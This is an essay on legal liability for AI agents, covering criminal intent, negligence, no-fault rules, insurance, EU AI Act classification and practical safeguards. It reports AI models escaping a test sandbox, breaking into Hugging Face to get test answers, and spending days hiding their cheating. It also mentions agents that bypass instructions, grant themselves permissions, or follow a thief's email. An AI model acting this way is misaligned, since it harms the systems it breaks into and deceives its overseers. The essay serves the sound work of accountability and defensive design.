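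The burst pipe would probably count as collaborative planning, because switching to maintenance mode was a way of cutting the bill, however foolish. The owner would probably owe nothing, and the maker might be liable for letting the agent disable frost protection without asking.

The comparison with a contractor is weak because a victim can sue a human contractor but not software. Yao would let the victim sue the developer instead, which may be good policy, but the contractor rule doesn't require it. The strict liability for drift is also less strict than it sounds, because it rests on a claim of defective design. Most American courts would ask whether a reasonable alternative design existed, so the victim could still lose if nobody yet knew how to prevent the drift.

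### Crimes that nobody intended

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The models were being tested on their hacking ability and, according to Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill*, broke in to get the answers. Anthropic soon disclosed that its own models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during similar tests. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) note in *AI Gone Rogue* that no human had directly instructed OpenAI's models to break in.

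At a Senate subcommittee hearing on 30 September, Chris Painter, president of the evaluator METR, testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents and that roughly 700 took part in the Hugging Face intrusion. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that the agents also spent days trying to hide their cheating.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that if they took any long report on the events and replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee", it "would read like a criminal indictment". Johnson (2026) explains in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* why an actual indictment is unlikely. Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI is known to have asked for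 or suggested the break-in. Leonard Bailey, who used to head a cybersecurity unit at the Department of Justice, said he wouldn't rely on the Act as it stands for these cases.

According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), Ohm likewise told the hearing that hacking law and other criminal laws could be limited because they require proof of intent, a standard written for human perpetrators. He thought victims might succeed with civil claims such as negligence or product liability, and that regulators could use the ban on unfair and deceptive practices. But he expected years of confusing case law and preferred a new statute.

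One of his proposals was to amend the hacking act so that consumers could sue developers and deployers over an agent's cyberattack, according to LaCasse in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*. The Act already allows some victims to sue, but only over a violation of it, so the intent problem also arises in civil court. He also proposed strict liability where an agent causes serious injury or death, and Liu would extend it to damage to critical infrastructure.

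A user who orders a crime presents no such problem. If a man tells an agent to break into his former employer's payroll system, he intends the break-in and the agent is only his means. His instructions may be the best evidence against him. Criminal law also treats a person who acts through an unwitting helper, such as a courier who doesn't know what is in the parcel, as the one who commits the crime.

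Some users are harder to judge because they neither order wrongdoing nor clearly rule it out. A sales manager might tell an agent to get a rival's price list by Friday "however you can", which could include hacking. Krook would make it an offence to knowingly bypass an AI system's guardrails, and would hold users strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge. The second proposal might make the manager liable, but it might also make a pensioner liable for a risk he had never heard of, if courts judged common knowledge by what other people know.

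Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, fears that an agent could commit what would be a crime if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable". *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes this from a Bloomberg report. His warning is fair for criminal law but too pessimistic about civil claims, which often require only carelessness. In September a campaign group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion, seeking a court order against further unauthorised access rather than damages. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". California filed its own case on 16 November, alleging that OpenAI had knowingly tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards.

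### Foreseeing the next incident

Earlier incidents are a good reply to the claim that nobody could have foreseen an agent's conduct. Elimu Kajunju, a technology lawyer, told Johnson that only the organisation behind the first such hack could claim not to have known that its agents might do this. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) apply the point to anyone who deploys an agent. They argue that deployers ought to know such harm is possible because there are published incidents of agents exceeding their instructions, and that an agent's unpredictability is itself part of the foreseeable risk.

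They rely on the rule that a defendant need only foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it happens. One of the cases they cite is *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963). Post Office workers in Edinburgh left a manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that burned him badly. The House of Lords found for the boy because it was foreseeable that a child might burn himself on a lamp, even though the explosion was not.

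By the same reasoning, the Leeds owner could foresee that boiler trouble might burst a pipe. But the bookseller must also show that the owner or the maker failed to take a reasonable precaution. It would have been hard to name one before the flood, but once newspapers had reported it, any maker that left maintenance mode open to its agent would look careless. The gap is therefore widest for the first victims of each new kind of failure. It may not close for good, because makers keep releasing models that can do new things.

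The reply also depends on people hearing about incidents. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes two earlier incidents that came to light only after the Hugging Face intrusion. One, in May, involved RubyGems, a library of shared code, and the other was a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. Senator Andy Kim worried at the hearing that companies may never report many others. Even when a laboratory accident is well publicised, a shopkeeper learns much less from it than a laboratory does.

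Foreseeability helps less in a criminal case. The law professor Ryan Calo thinks a prosecutor would have to show at least recklessness, meaning that a company or individual was "substantially certain the crime would occur" and went ahead anyway. According to the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab, he also said that showing someone could have anticipated a similar incident "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen". But a defendant could anticipate that some model might hack someone without being substantially certain that a particular model would.

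Yao accepts that developers can foresee failures in general, which helps to establish that they owe some duty of care. But that foreseeability does not show how a court should divide the loss among a developer, a deployer and a user who could all have foreseen the same failure.

### The moral crumple zone

When responsibility is unclear, people tend to blame whoever was closest to the accident. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system absorbs the blame, even if the operator had little control, and so protects the system and the company behind it.

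One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a confused crew suddenly had to fly the plane by hand. The pilots made serious mistakes, but years of automated flying had given them little practice at manual control. Much of the public criticism still focused on them.

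The assistant in Leeds could end up in the same position. Suppose she has an hour each morning to approve 300 refunds, or 12 seconds for each. If one goes to a thief, the log will show that she approved it, but not that she had no time to look up the order. The software company and her employer can both say that a human made the decision. Courts that rely on logs, as Yao recommends, would also need to know how much work the person was doing.

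Sometimes the nearest human is careless. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was streaming a television show. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Federal investigators criticised both the driver and Uber's supervision of its drivers. So Elish's idea doesn't excuse a careless operator, but it is a reason to look at whoever designed the job as well.

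A user who switches an agent to autonomous mode has more control than the assistant, since she chose to do it freely. Yao would assign her more of the blame if that choice was informed and specific. But if she had only told the agent to send replies by itself, and it invented damaging claims about a stranger and sent them, Yao would still consider the product defective.

### Liability without fault

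The simplest remedy is to remove the need to prove fault. *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, an online essay prompted by the Hugging Face intrusion, proposes that whoever deploys a model should be liable for its actions as if the deployer had taken them. California's AB 316, by contrast, only stops defendants from blaming the AI's autonomy, and victims must still prove their case. Under the essay's rule, the bookseller would need to show only that the agent caused the flood and what the flood cost him.

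The rule would also cover crimes. If an offence required intent, a court would ask whether the AI had intended the act. Several readers objected. One said that a man whose dog bites somebody should pay for the stitches, but that it would be "frankly deranged" to treat him as if he had bitten the victim. The objection seems right, and the rule could also be hard to apply. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* warns that agents can do things that humans find very hard, so judges and jurors may struggle to imagine a person doing the same.

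Civil liability without fault is more promising. Suppose 10,000 shops use the heating agent, and each year ten of them flood a neighbour, causing £8,000 of damage each time. The total is £80,000 a year, or £8 per shop. The damage occurs with or without a no-fault rule, but the rule makes the businesses that benefit from the agent pay for it, when otherwise the ten neighbours might have to. After a few winters, the maker can estimate how many shops will have a flood, though not which ones.

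Another reader of the essay noticed that companies have more reason to study their models' dangers if they must pay for harm whether or not they were negligent. Under negligence law, a company that studies its model's dangers and then releases the model creates evidence that a victim can use in court, so it may be legally safer not to study them.

Cost becomes a problem when nobody can estimate the losses. Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability would impede the use of agents if deployers had no practical way to manage or insure the risk. The rule also compensates victims only as far as the defendant can pay. A reader of the essay predicted that individuals would set up a limited company just to run their AI. If that company had only £500, the bookseller could recover no more than that.

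### Compulsory insurance and shared liability

Compulsory insurance, like that for drivers, gives victims a good chance of being paid even when the liable party has no money, at least up to the policy limit. The insurer's costs and profit might raise the £8 per shop to £12. Yao mentions that the insurer HSB announced AI liability cover for small businesses in March 2026, so a market has begun to form.

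The insurance's effect on incentives depends on how premiums are set. If every shop pays £12 however it runs its agent, the insurance gives none of them a reason to be careful. Yao suggests that insurers could use agents' logs to set premiums and charge less for systems with good safeguards. That is sensible, though insurers will have little history to base premiums on at first.

Insurance also works best when accidents are independent, and agents that run on the same software may fail together. If a bad update made 2,000 of the 10,000 shops flood their neighbours on one cold night, the claims would come to £16 million, while a year's premiums would total only £120,000. Insurers would have to cap their cover, buy reinsurance or rely on a government guarantee. For private users, it would make more sense for the maker to buy a single policy and include it in the subscription than for every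 family with a holiday-booking agent to arrange its own.

Joint liability is the most familiar of these remedies. In the Fresno flood, for example, the neighbour could collect everything from the householder, leaving him to pursue the maker. This helps the bookseller if either the shop or the software company can pay. Joint liability costs little to introduce, but whoever pays may not find it worthwhile to sue the other for its share. A software company that had paid £8,000 might spend more than £3,200 on lawyers to recover the shop's 40% share. Software companies might also become more selective about their customers if they risked having to pay for insolvent ones.

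But joint liability only helps when somebody is liable. If both the owner and the maker took reasonable care, the bookseller could sue them jointly and still get nothing, unless a no-fault rule also applies.

None of these remedies helps if nobody can trace the agent, and Krook lists anonymous users among the main dangers. A compensation fund could pay victims in such cases, and Yao accepts that funds may be needed where the liable party has no money. Fees from makers could finance the fund. But unless regulators adjusted the fees, a careful maker would pay as much as a reckless one, so the fund would give makers no incentive to take care.

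ARI's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) had already called for research into combining several approaches to liability. For physical harm to strangers, the best combination is probably civil liability without fault, backed by compulsory insurance. Ohm's narrower proposal would cost less because it covers only the most serious harms, but it would leave the bookseller to pay for his own stock.

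Congress hasn't settled on either. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would, as Hawley described it, make AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. It would not help someone harmed by an agent that careful people built and ran. A draft by Representative Lori Trahan would hold developers responsible even if they took reasonable care. Johnson (2026) reported in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* on 2 December that House Democrats wanted new rules for AI companies, while Republicans complained that the government wasn't enforcing existing laws.

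## Who decides what an agent is for

It often matters in law whether a user went outside a product's purpose. In the EU, the answer can decide whether a business has a deployer's modest duties or a provider's heavy ones. It can also affect whether a maker may blame the user for an accident. A drill's purpose is obvious from its shape, so a court would hardly need the manual to decide whether someone had misused it. A general office agent has no such obvious purpose, because the same subscription can answer customers, balance accounts or rank job applicants, and its maker probably hopes buyers will think of more uses.

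Gardhouse and colleagues trace the difficulty to the AI Act's assumption that a system's limits are settled when it is deployed and that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards. But an agent can do new things whenever its user connects another account. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) instead classify agents by the field they work in, the actions they take and the people whose rights those actions affect. An agent that answers customers and processes refunds mainly triggers transparency and data protection rules, but it becomes high-risk if a business builds it into credit or insurance decisions, even if the software is identical. They want makers to list everything an agent can do to the outside world and everyone it may affect. The list would be useful, but somebody would still have to say which of those actions the agent is for.

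### A bicycle shop that offers credit

A bicycle shop in Utrecht lets customers pay for €3,000 electric bikes in monthly instalments. The owner tells her office agent to read applicants' bank statements and decide who qualifies. This is a high-risk use under the AI Act because it assesses people's creditworthiness. The agent mistakes a nurse's rent for loan repayments and rejects her application.

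The maker's terms forbid credit decisions without human review. Its instructions explain how to connect a mailbox and an accounts package but don't mention credit. Its advertisement shows a shopkeeper whose agent approves payment plans before breakfast. By default, the agent sends its decisions without asking anyone. The maker's usage data show that 300 of its 5,000 retail customers use the agent this way.

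Going by the terms, the owner misused the agent. Going by the advertisement, she did what the maker invited her to do.

The terms of service are the only one of these sources that the owner formally accepted, but the maker wrote them largely to protect itself. The AI Act's definition of intended purpose lists instructions and advertising but not terms of service, though a court could count them among the provider's "statements". Instructions are good evidence when they address the task, but here they don't. The advertisement may be why the owner bought the agent, and it would be unfair to let the maker profit from a promise that its terms withdraw.

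The definition doesn't mention default settings either, but the maker chose them, and they show what it expected most customers to do. A default of sending credit decisions without asking is hard to reconcile with a term requiring someone to review them. Customers' behavior is weaker evidence of purpose, because otherwise any misuse would become an intended use once enough people took it up. But the 300 shops show that the maker could foresee this use.

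### What the makers' terms ask of users

Real terms resemble those in the Utrecht case. Makers revise them often, so the dates matter. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibited automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas, including employment, housing and credit, without human review. Google's December 2024 policy on prohibited uses of generative AI had a similar rule for automated decisions that seriously harm people's rights. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 required users to have a qualified professional review consumer-facing output in fields such as law, finance and employment before anyone relied on it, and to disclose that AI was involved.

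OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. Its MIT licence allows any use, but an owner who connects it to a commercial model must still follow the model maker's policy. So a company that has never seen the agent may set the rules on its use.

Developers also call for supervision through product design and warnings. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it trained the agent to ask before making a purchase and to refuse bank transfers, and required users to watch during certain tasks, such as sending email. In Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, the option to skip approval prompts has "dangerously" in its name. Anthropic warned in 2025 that using this option could lead to lost or stolen data, and advised running it in a container (a type of sandbox) without internet access. Google named the equivalent option in Gemini CLI "YOLO mode" and turned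 on a sandbox by default when a user chose it. In early 2026 OpenClaw's documentation stated that no set-up was perfectly secure, while the default settings gave the agent full access to the owner's computer in the main session.

The makers accept little liability if something goes wrong. In 2025 OpenAI's terms for American consumers limited its liability to the greater of $100 or the last twelve months' fees. Anthropic's limit was the greater of $100 or six months' fees. A subscriber paying $20 a month could recover at most $240 from OpenAI or $120 from Anthropic, even if an agent had destroyed years of work. OpenClaw's licence disclaims all liability. OpenAI's terms also required business customers to indemnify the company, meaning they had to cover its losses if somebody else sued over their use of the service.

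These documents describe some dangers quite precisely but are much less precise about purpose, because they mostly forbid certain uses and leave everything else open.

### The Commission's draft guidelines

In the EU, a maker may soon find it harder to advertise an agent for everything while excluding risky uses in its terms. Under the twelfth paragraph of the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), if a maker presents a system as broadly useful and doesn't consistently limit it or exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose will include those uses and it will count as high-risk. This applies particularly where the system is capable of such uses and the maker could reasonably foresee them.

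Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the maker's examples or general marketing promote them. Under the draft, any limits should be "clearly, concretely, and coherently described across all materials". Those materials include contracts, terms of service and usage policies, so the draft covers more documents than the Act's own definition names. The maker does the initial assessment, and national authorities supervise it.

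The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads the paragraph as presuming that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes, and thinks this may set a demanding standard. The firm notes that many makers advertise general-purpose AI for recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions.

Once the high-risk rules apply in December 2027, the bicycle shop would be the deployer of a high-risk system and the maker would be its provider. As with the removals company in Lyon, this would follow from the advertisement, regardless of what the terms excluded.

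The exclusion might fail even without the advertisement. A policy that forbids credit decisions "without human review" seems to allow them with review, so it puts a condition on a high-risk use rather than excluding it. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines on classification of high-risk AI systems* explains that human involvement has no effect on classification under the draft. The policies of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic described above all rely on human review, so on this reading they may not keep a general agent out of the high-risk category.

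If the maker then withdrew the advertisement, changed the default and ruled out credit decisions in every document, the agent would probably stop being high-risk. The 300 shops that kept using it for credit would then risk becoming providers themselves, even though they had changed nothing they did. The draft says makers should describe their limits consistently but doesn't require them to make the agent refuse forbidden tasks, so a maker could comply just by editing its documents.

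The paragraph also has a legal weakness. The AI Act defines foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose, yet the draft relies partly on foreseeability to bring uses inside that purpose when the maker hasn't excluded them. A maker could argue that the Commission has stretched the definition of intended purpose. The Commission could reply that a company that sells an agent for "anything" has specified a very wide purpose and can't complain when a regulator holds it to that. This reply seems right for makers that advertise that way, but less so for one whose documents merely fail to mention credit.

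The European Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 and gave businesses until 23 July to comment, according to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026). Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) reports that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. None had appeared by early December. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

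### Google's AI summaries in Munich

A maker can also try to limit its responsibility by telling people to check what the AI produces. A German court rejected a version of this defence on 28 May 2026, in a case the press reported in June.

Google's search box suggested adding the German word for "scam" to the name of a publisher, Verlagshaus24. Anyone who accepted the suggestion saw an AI summary that began with "Yes" and linked the publisher to subscription traps and other dubious practices. The first source it cited was a law firm's article that didn't mention the publisher. The publisher and its subsidiary complained by email on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address, so they used its online form. A similar summary appeared on 10 February.

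The regional court, LG München I (2026), ordered Google not to repeat most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. Under German law, search engines normally have to act only after someone tells them about an obvious violation. The court refused to extend this protection to the summaries, because they arranged material in new wording and contained claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. It treated the summaries as Google's own statements because Google had introduced the AI and offered it to the public, and only Google could influence its algorithms.

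Google argued that sensible users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court accepted that users might be able to check, but held that this doesn't normally free a speaker from liability for a false statement. It compared the summary with a newspaper's front page, which many people read without turning to the article inside. It added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every link. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026) explains the reasoning in detail in English.

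The ruling is an interim order from a court of first instance. A Google spokesperson described it as "not yet final", according to Security Management. *When AI commits character assassination* (Xpert.Digital, 2026) reports that Google planned to appeal, arguing that the case concerned narrow errors rather than the way the summaries work in general. The court only ordered Google to stop, which German law allows without proof of fault, so the ruling gives little guidance on when a company must pay damages or how it should share them with a user.

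Four days later a Berlin court decided a different case in Google's favour. Google's summaries had named branded perfumes and pointed readers to cheaper imitations. The court found that this was not trademark use by Google, partly because the summaries stayed close to the search results and linked each statement to one of them. SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) treats the two decisions as compatible. The further an answer goes beyond its sources, the more likely a court is to treat it as the company's own.

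### From summaries to agents

The Munich reasoning carries over best to agents that write to people. Suppose a caterer in Cologne uses an agent to answer enquiries, and it falsely tells a customer that a rival failed a hygiene inspection. A disclaimer that AI can make mistakes should not protect whoever is responsible for the statement. The customer has little reason to check it, and the rival may not know about it.

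But the ruling doesn't settle who that is. Google both offered the AI to the public and controlled it. In Cologne the caterer offers the agent to customers, while a software company controls most of how it works. In *AI and Liability*, the security expert Schneier (2026) discusses the German ruling and would hold the caterer responsible, because "AI agents are agents of the person or organization that deploys them". This rule is harder to apply to a personal shopping agent, because both the company that runs it and the consumer who uses it could be said to deploy it. Schneier asks whether Visa, which is developing such agents with OpenAI, will take responsibility for purchases its customers don't want.

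One of the Munich court's reasons is also weaker for agents. The court worried that the publishers would have nobody to sue, because the websites Google cited had never made the false claims, whereas the rival in Cologne can at least sue the caterer.

An agent that deletes a file or pays a bill makes no statement, so the ruling doesn't apply to it directly. The defence that people can check for themselves is even less convincing here, because a reader can check a summary before relying on it, but checking is little use once an agent has sent the money. The defence is stronger if the agent showed the user the amount and the recipient, and the user approved the payment.

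The same Munich court had considered the user's role in a 2025 copyright case about song lyrics. According to the editors' summary published by Gesetze Bayern (2025), the operator of a language model is responsible for infringing output because it controls what the model produces. That control can pass to a user who provokes the output, but not to one who enters a simple prompt. By analogy, a user who tricks an agent past its safeguards would take on much more responsibility than one who tells it to deal with the morning's complaints. The analogy is loose, since copying lyrics is very different from emptying a bank account, but the distinction is sensible.

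### What a contract can and cannot do

A contract between a maker and a user can settle how they share a loss. In the Leeds theft, a court might have held the software company liable for £760 of the shop's £1,900 loss. If the shop paid £30 a month and the contract capped the company's liability at a year's fees, the shop would recover only £360. In England, a court could refuse to enforce an unreasonable cap in a company's standard terms, and no contract can exclude liability for negligently causing death or injury. Consumers have further protection against unfair terms.

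The contract can't take away the rights of somebody who never agreed to it. If the caterer's rival loses €20,000 of business, the cap in the software company's terms doesn't reduce the rival's claim against the company. But an indemnity in the same terms might let the company recover the €20,000 from the caterer after paying the rival, which would shift the loss to the caterer. If the caterer is bankrupt, the indemnity is worth very little and the software company bears the loss.

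A notice can weaken a third party's claim if they see it in time. If a shop's chat window tells customers that the agent can't agree to discounts above 10%, a customer who gets 40% off will find it harder to hold the shop to the deal. A notice that the shop accepts no responsibility for anything its agent says is much less likely to work, particularly against a consumer.

Warnings can also matter to third parties who never read them. Unlike a disclaimer, which is meant to shift the cost of an accident, a warning gives the user a chance to prevent one. Suppose the software company warns the caterer that the agent sometimes invents facts about competitors, and explains how to block the subject. If the caterer ignores this and the agent invents something about a rival, the rival can use the warning as evidence that the caterer was careless. The warning may therefore make it easier to sue the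 user, but it doesn't necessarily protect the maker, which knew about the fault and might have been able to block the subject itself.

### The makers' best argument

Makers can fairly argue that clear instructions should matter. A general agent is valuable because its maker doesn't have to approve each use in advance. If the maker had to block every risky task because its other customers had ignored a plain instruction, the bicycle shop's agent might refuse to discuss anyone's finances, and the owner couldn't use it to chase an unpaid invoice.

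The AI Act partly supports this argument, since it requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the provider's instructions. Under the Commission's draft, exclusions also count if they are clear and consistent. If they never counted, a company could hardly sell a general-purpose agent in Europe without treating it as high-risk.

The argument is strongest when an instruction is specific and a user can follow it without giving up what she paid for. Anthropic, for example, advises programmers to skip approval prompts only inside a container without internet access. It names the danger and gives them a practical alternative, and the option's name is also a warning. A programmer who ignores all this and loses her own files has a weak complaint.

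An instruction to review everything the agent does is much less persuasive if the maker sells the agent to work overnight. To follow it, the user would have to stay up with the agent or redo most of the work in the morning. The Munich court made much the same point about having to check every link.

A maker can rely less on even a clear instruction once it knows that customers are ignoring it. The company in Utrecht can see that 300 shops let its agent decide on credit. It could make the agent stop and ask for a reviewer's name before sending a refusal. This would take those shops a few minutes a day, and the nurse might have got her bicycle if the check had been in place.

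## Which safeguards reasonable care requires

The owner of the bicycle shop in Utrecht could also have read the refusals herself before they went out. The law requires this of her only if a reasonable shopkeeper would have done it. Judges have decided very few cases about AI agents, so they will have to work out what is reasonable from older cases.

### How a court decides what is reasonable

A court compares the defendant with a reasonable person in the same position, so a shop owner who honestly believed that a stranger's email couldn't fool her agent may still have been careless. In *Wells v Cooper* (1958), a visitor fell when a door handle fitted by the householder came off in his hand. The English Court of Appeal asked what a reasonably competent carpenter would have done on such a small domestic job, regardless of the householder's own skill. It didn't require the standard of a professional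 working for pay, and the householder won. By analogy, a person who connects an agent to a bank account should do it as well as a careful amateur would.

What a reasonable user should know changes over time, and official guidance helps establish when users should have known about a risk. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced the six agencies' joint guidance on 1 May. Five days later, Missouri Rural Health Information Center's *Agencies Warn of Agentic AI Cybersecurity Risks* (2026) relayed the warning to health providers. The guidance is not binding, but a hospital that gave an agent unrestricted access that June would struggle to argue that the danger was unknown. British courts use the Highway Code in a similar way, but a statute expressly lets them treat a breach of the Code as evidence of fault, and no statute does that for guidance on agents.

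Courts also consider common practice in a trade, but a careless practice is not excused because it is common. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two American tugs lost their coal barges in a gale that radio forecasts had predicted. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, and nor did most other tugs. Judge Learned Hand still held the two tugs unseaworthy, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a cheap and useful device. A small shop that gives its agents full access to everything could lose in court for the same reason, even if most small shops do the same.

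Fifteen years later, in *United States v. Carroll Towing*, Hand proposed a formula: a defendant is careless if they fail to take a precaution whose burden is smaller than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. English judges weigh the same factors but seldom calculate the result. In either country, the claimant must also show that the missing safeguard would have prevented or reduced the harm. Even if the Leeds owner had no backups, for example, that wouldn't support a claim over the theft, because backups wouldn't have stopped it.

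### The cost test with invented figures

In an example with invented figures, a joinery business in Namur lets an agent pay suppliers and manage its files, and a serious failure would cost the business €200,000. Without safeguards, the chance of such a failure is 1% a year, so the expected loss is €2,000 a year. Safeguards costing €600 a year cut the chance to 0.1% and the expected loss to €200. Leaving them out would be careless, because they reduce the expected loss by €1,800 a year, three times what they cost.

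A hobbyist runs the same agent at home, where the most he can lose is €2,000. The same package would save him only €18 a year, so it isn't worth €600 to him. But he is also the treasurer of a sailing club with €150,000 in savings, and if he connects the agent to the club's account, the package becomes worth buying.

| User | Amount at risk | Expected yearly loss without safeguards | Expected yearly loss with them | Saving after the €600 cost |
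|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joinery business | €200,000 | €2,000 | €200 | €1,200 |
| Hobbyist, own money only | €2,000 | €20 | €2 | minus €582 |
| Hobbyist, with the club's money | €152,000 | €1,520 | €152 | €768 |

At these odds, the package pays for itself once about €66,700 is at risk, whoever owns the money. But the user's legal duty depends on whose money it is. The hobbyist owes the club a duty to look after its roof fund. He has no such duty to protect his own €2,000, and his carelessness with it would matter mainly if he sued the agent's maker and the maker asked the court to reduce his claim.

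A package that is worth its price overall can also include safeguards that aren't. Suppose €100 of the €600 pays for setting up narrow permissions, which alone cut the chance of loss from 1% to 0.3%. The other €500 pays for a monitoring service that cuts it further, to 0.1%. For the joinery business, the permissions reduce the expected loss by €1,400 a year, and the monitoring reduces it by only €400. On those figures, a court could blame the business for leaving out the permissions but hardly for leaving out the monitoring.

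The test's weakness is that nobody knows whether the chance of a loss is really 1%. If it were 0.2% and the package still removed nine-tenths of it, the joinery business would save only €360 and could reasonably refuse to pay €600. Each side in a lawsuit could hire an expert to support the figure it wanted. Judges would also know that the loss had happened, which tends to make it seem more likely than it was. They will probably focus more on whether a precaution was cheap and well known. The exact odds hardly matter for several of the safeguards below, because they cost almost nothing.

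### Narrow permissions and separate credentials

Giving the agent fewer permissions is the safeguard that does the most for the effort it takes. In Leeds, the payment account could have been set to refund only the card that each customer had originally used. The agent then could not have paid the thief, even with the approval prompt off.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by Singapore's digital regulator, IMDA, offers the rule of thumb that users shouldn't be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. A trainee who can't approve invoices shouldn't be able to get them approved by asking an agent. The framework also gives the example of a coding assistant that may not need to search the web because it already has the current software manuals, and without web access it can't read a malicious page.

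An agent with separate credentials has its own login instead of using its owner's. If something goes wrong, the owner can cancel the agent's login without locking herself out, and the records show which of them did what. The timing of permission checks also matters, because an intruder can exploit an approval that the system gave at start-up and never rechecked. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend credentials that expire when a job ends and fresh checks before sensitive actions.

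Narrow permissions don't prevent an agent from making mistakes in the tasks it is allowed to do, such as giving customers wrong answers. Permissions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. For example, an agent that can both read customer files and send email can send the files to a stranger. Users also tend to add permissions as they find new jobs for an agent and forget to remove them afterwards.

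### Why an instruction is weaker than a missing permission

Many users try to control an agent by telling it what not to do. The Leeds owner might have written "never send refunds to a new bank account" in the agent's settings, and that instruction would have worked on most days.

But the model reads an instruction as text alongside everything else, including the thief's email, and produces its next step from all of it. Training makes the model likely, though not certain, to give the owner's words priority. In a long task, the software may also shorten earlier text to save space and lose part of the instruction. If an agent receives 2,000 confusing or hostile messages in a year and follows the rule 99.5% of the time, it will break the rule about ten times.

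A missing permission doesn't depend on the model in this way. If the agent's login doesn't allow payments to new accounts, the bank's computer refuses the request, however persuasive the email was. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents may bypass system-level instructions to achieve their objectives, and that identical prompts can lead to different actions. Singapore's May update to its framework added advice on choosing between structural or rule-based controls and those that rely on a model or a prompt, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

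Instructions are still worth writing because they can cover behaviour that permission settings can't, such as being polite or treating a bereaved customer differently from one who has changed his mind about a purchase. But they are a poor choice where a single failure would be expensive and a permission setting could have prevented it. A user who relied on a sentence in a prompt to protect €150,000 would find that hard to defend in court.

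Withholding a permission from an agent is not an effective safeguard if the agent can grant it to itself. An agent with an administrator's login may be able to change its own permissions, or use a web browser to do what its other tools can't. The six agencies therefore advise organisations to prevent agents from changing their own permissions.

### Sandboxes and spending limits

A sandbox suits work that doesn't need real data or accounts, such as writing and testing code. If the agent wipes the disk, only a disposable copy is lost. But a sandbox protects only what is outside it. If a programmer copies the customer database into the sandbox and leaves the internet connection on, the agent can leak the data. It can do similar damage with a live password left in a settings file. Sandboxes can also fail, as OpenAI's did in July 2026 during a test of hacking ability, though most users don't run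 such tests.

An agent that pays bills can't do its job in a sandbox because it needs access to real money, so a spending limit is more useful. If the Leeds shop had capped refunds at £500 a night, the thief would have got at most £500 before the owner came to work, instead of £1,900. The cap should be set at the bank or payment company, where the agent can't change it. There should also be a limit over a longer period, because a thief who took £500 every night for a month would have £15,000.

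A payment limit doesn't stop an agent from agreeing to contracts. Sebastian Heyneman's agent agreed to a sponsorship of 24,000 Swiss francs without paying for it, so a cap on his card wouldn't have prevented the dispute. He would have needed to control what the agent could send and sign so that it couldn't accept contracts.

### Approval for irreversible actions

IMDA suggests reserving approval prompts for high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending messages and making payments, and for unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users could add their own thresholds depending on how much risk they accept, for instance by requiring approval for purchases above a certain price.

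The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add that the designer or operator, not the agent, must decide when to require approval. An agent that has misinterpreted a task may also be wrong about how serious its next step is. For example, if it wrongly identifies a file as a duplicate, it may delete the only copy without asking.

An approval also does little good if the person giving it can't tell a good action from a bad one. The Leeds owner would know what to check if asked "Pay £475 to an account this customer has never used?", but not if asked only "Allow refund of £475?" IMDA recommends short, clear requests instead of long logs or raw data. According to Baker McKenzie, the framework as updated in May also suggests monitoring how often people override the agent and how fast they respond, which should reveal supervisors who have stopped checking.

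### Backups, logs and a way to stop

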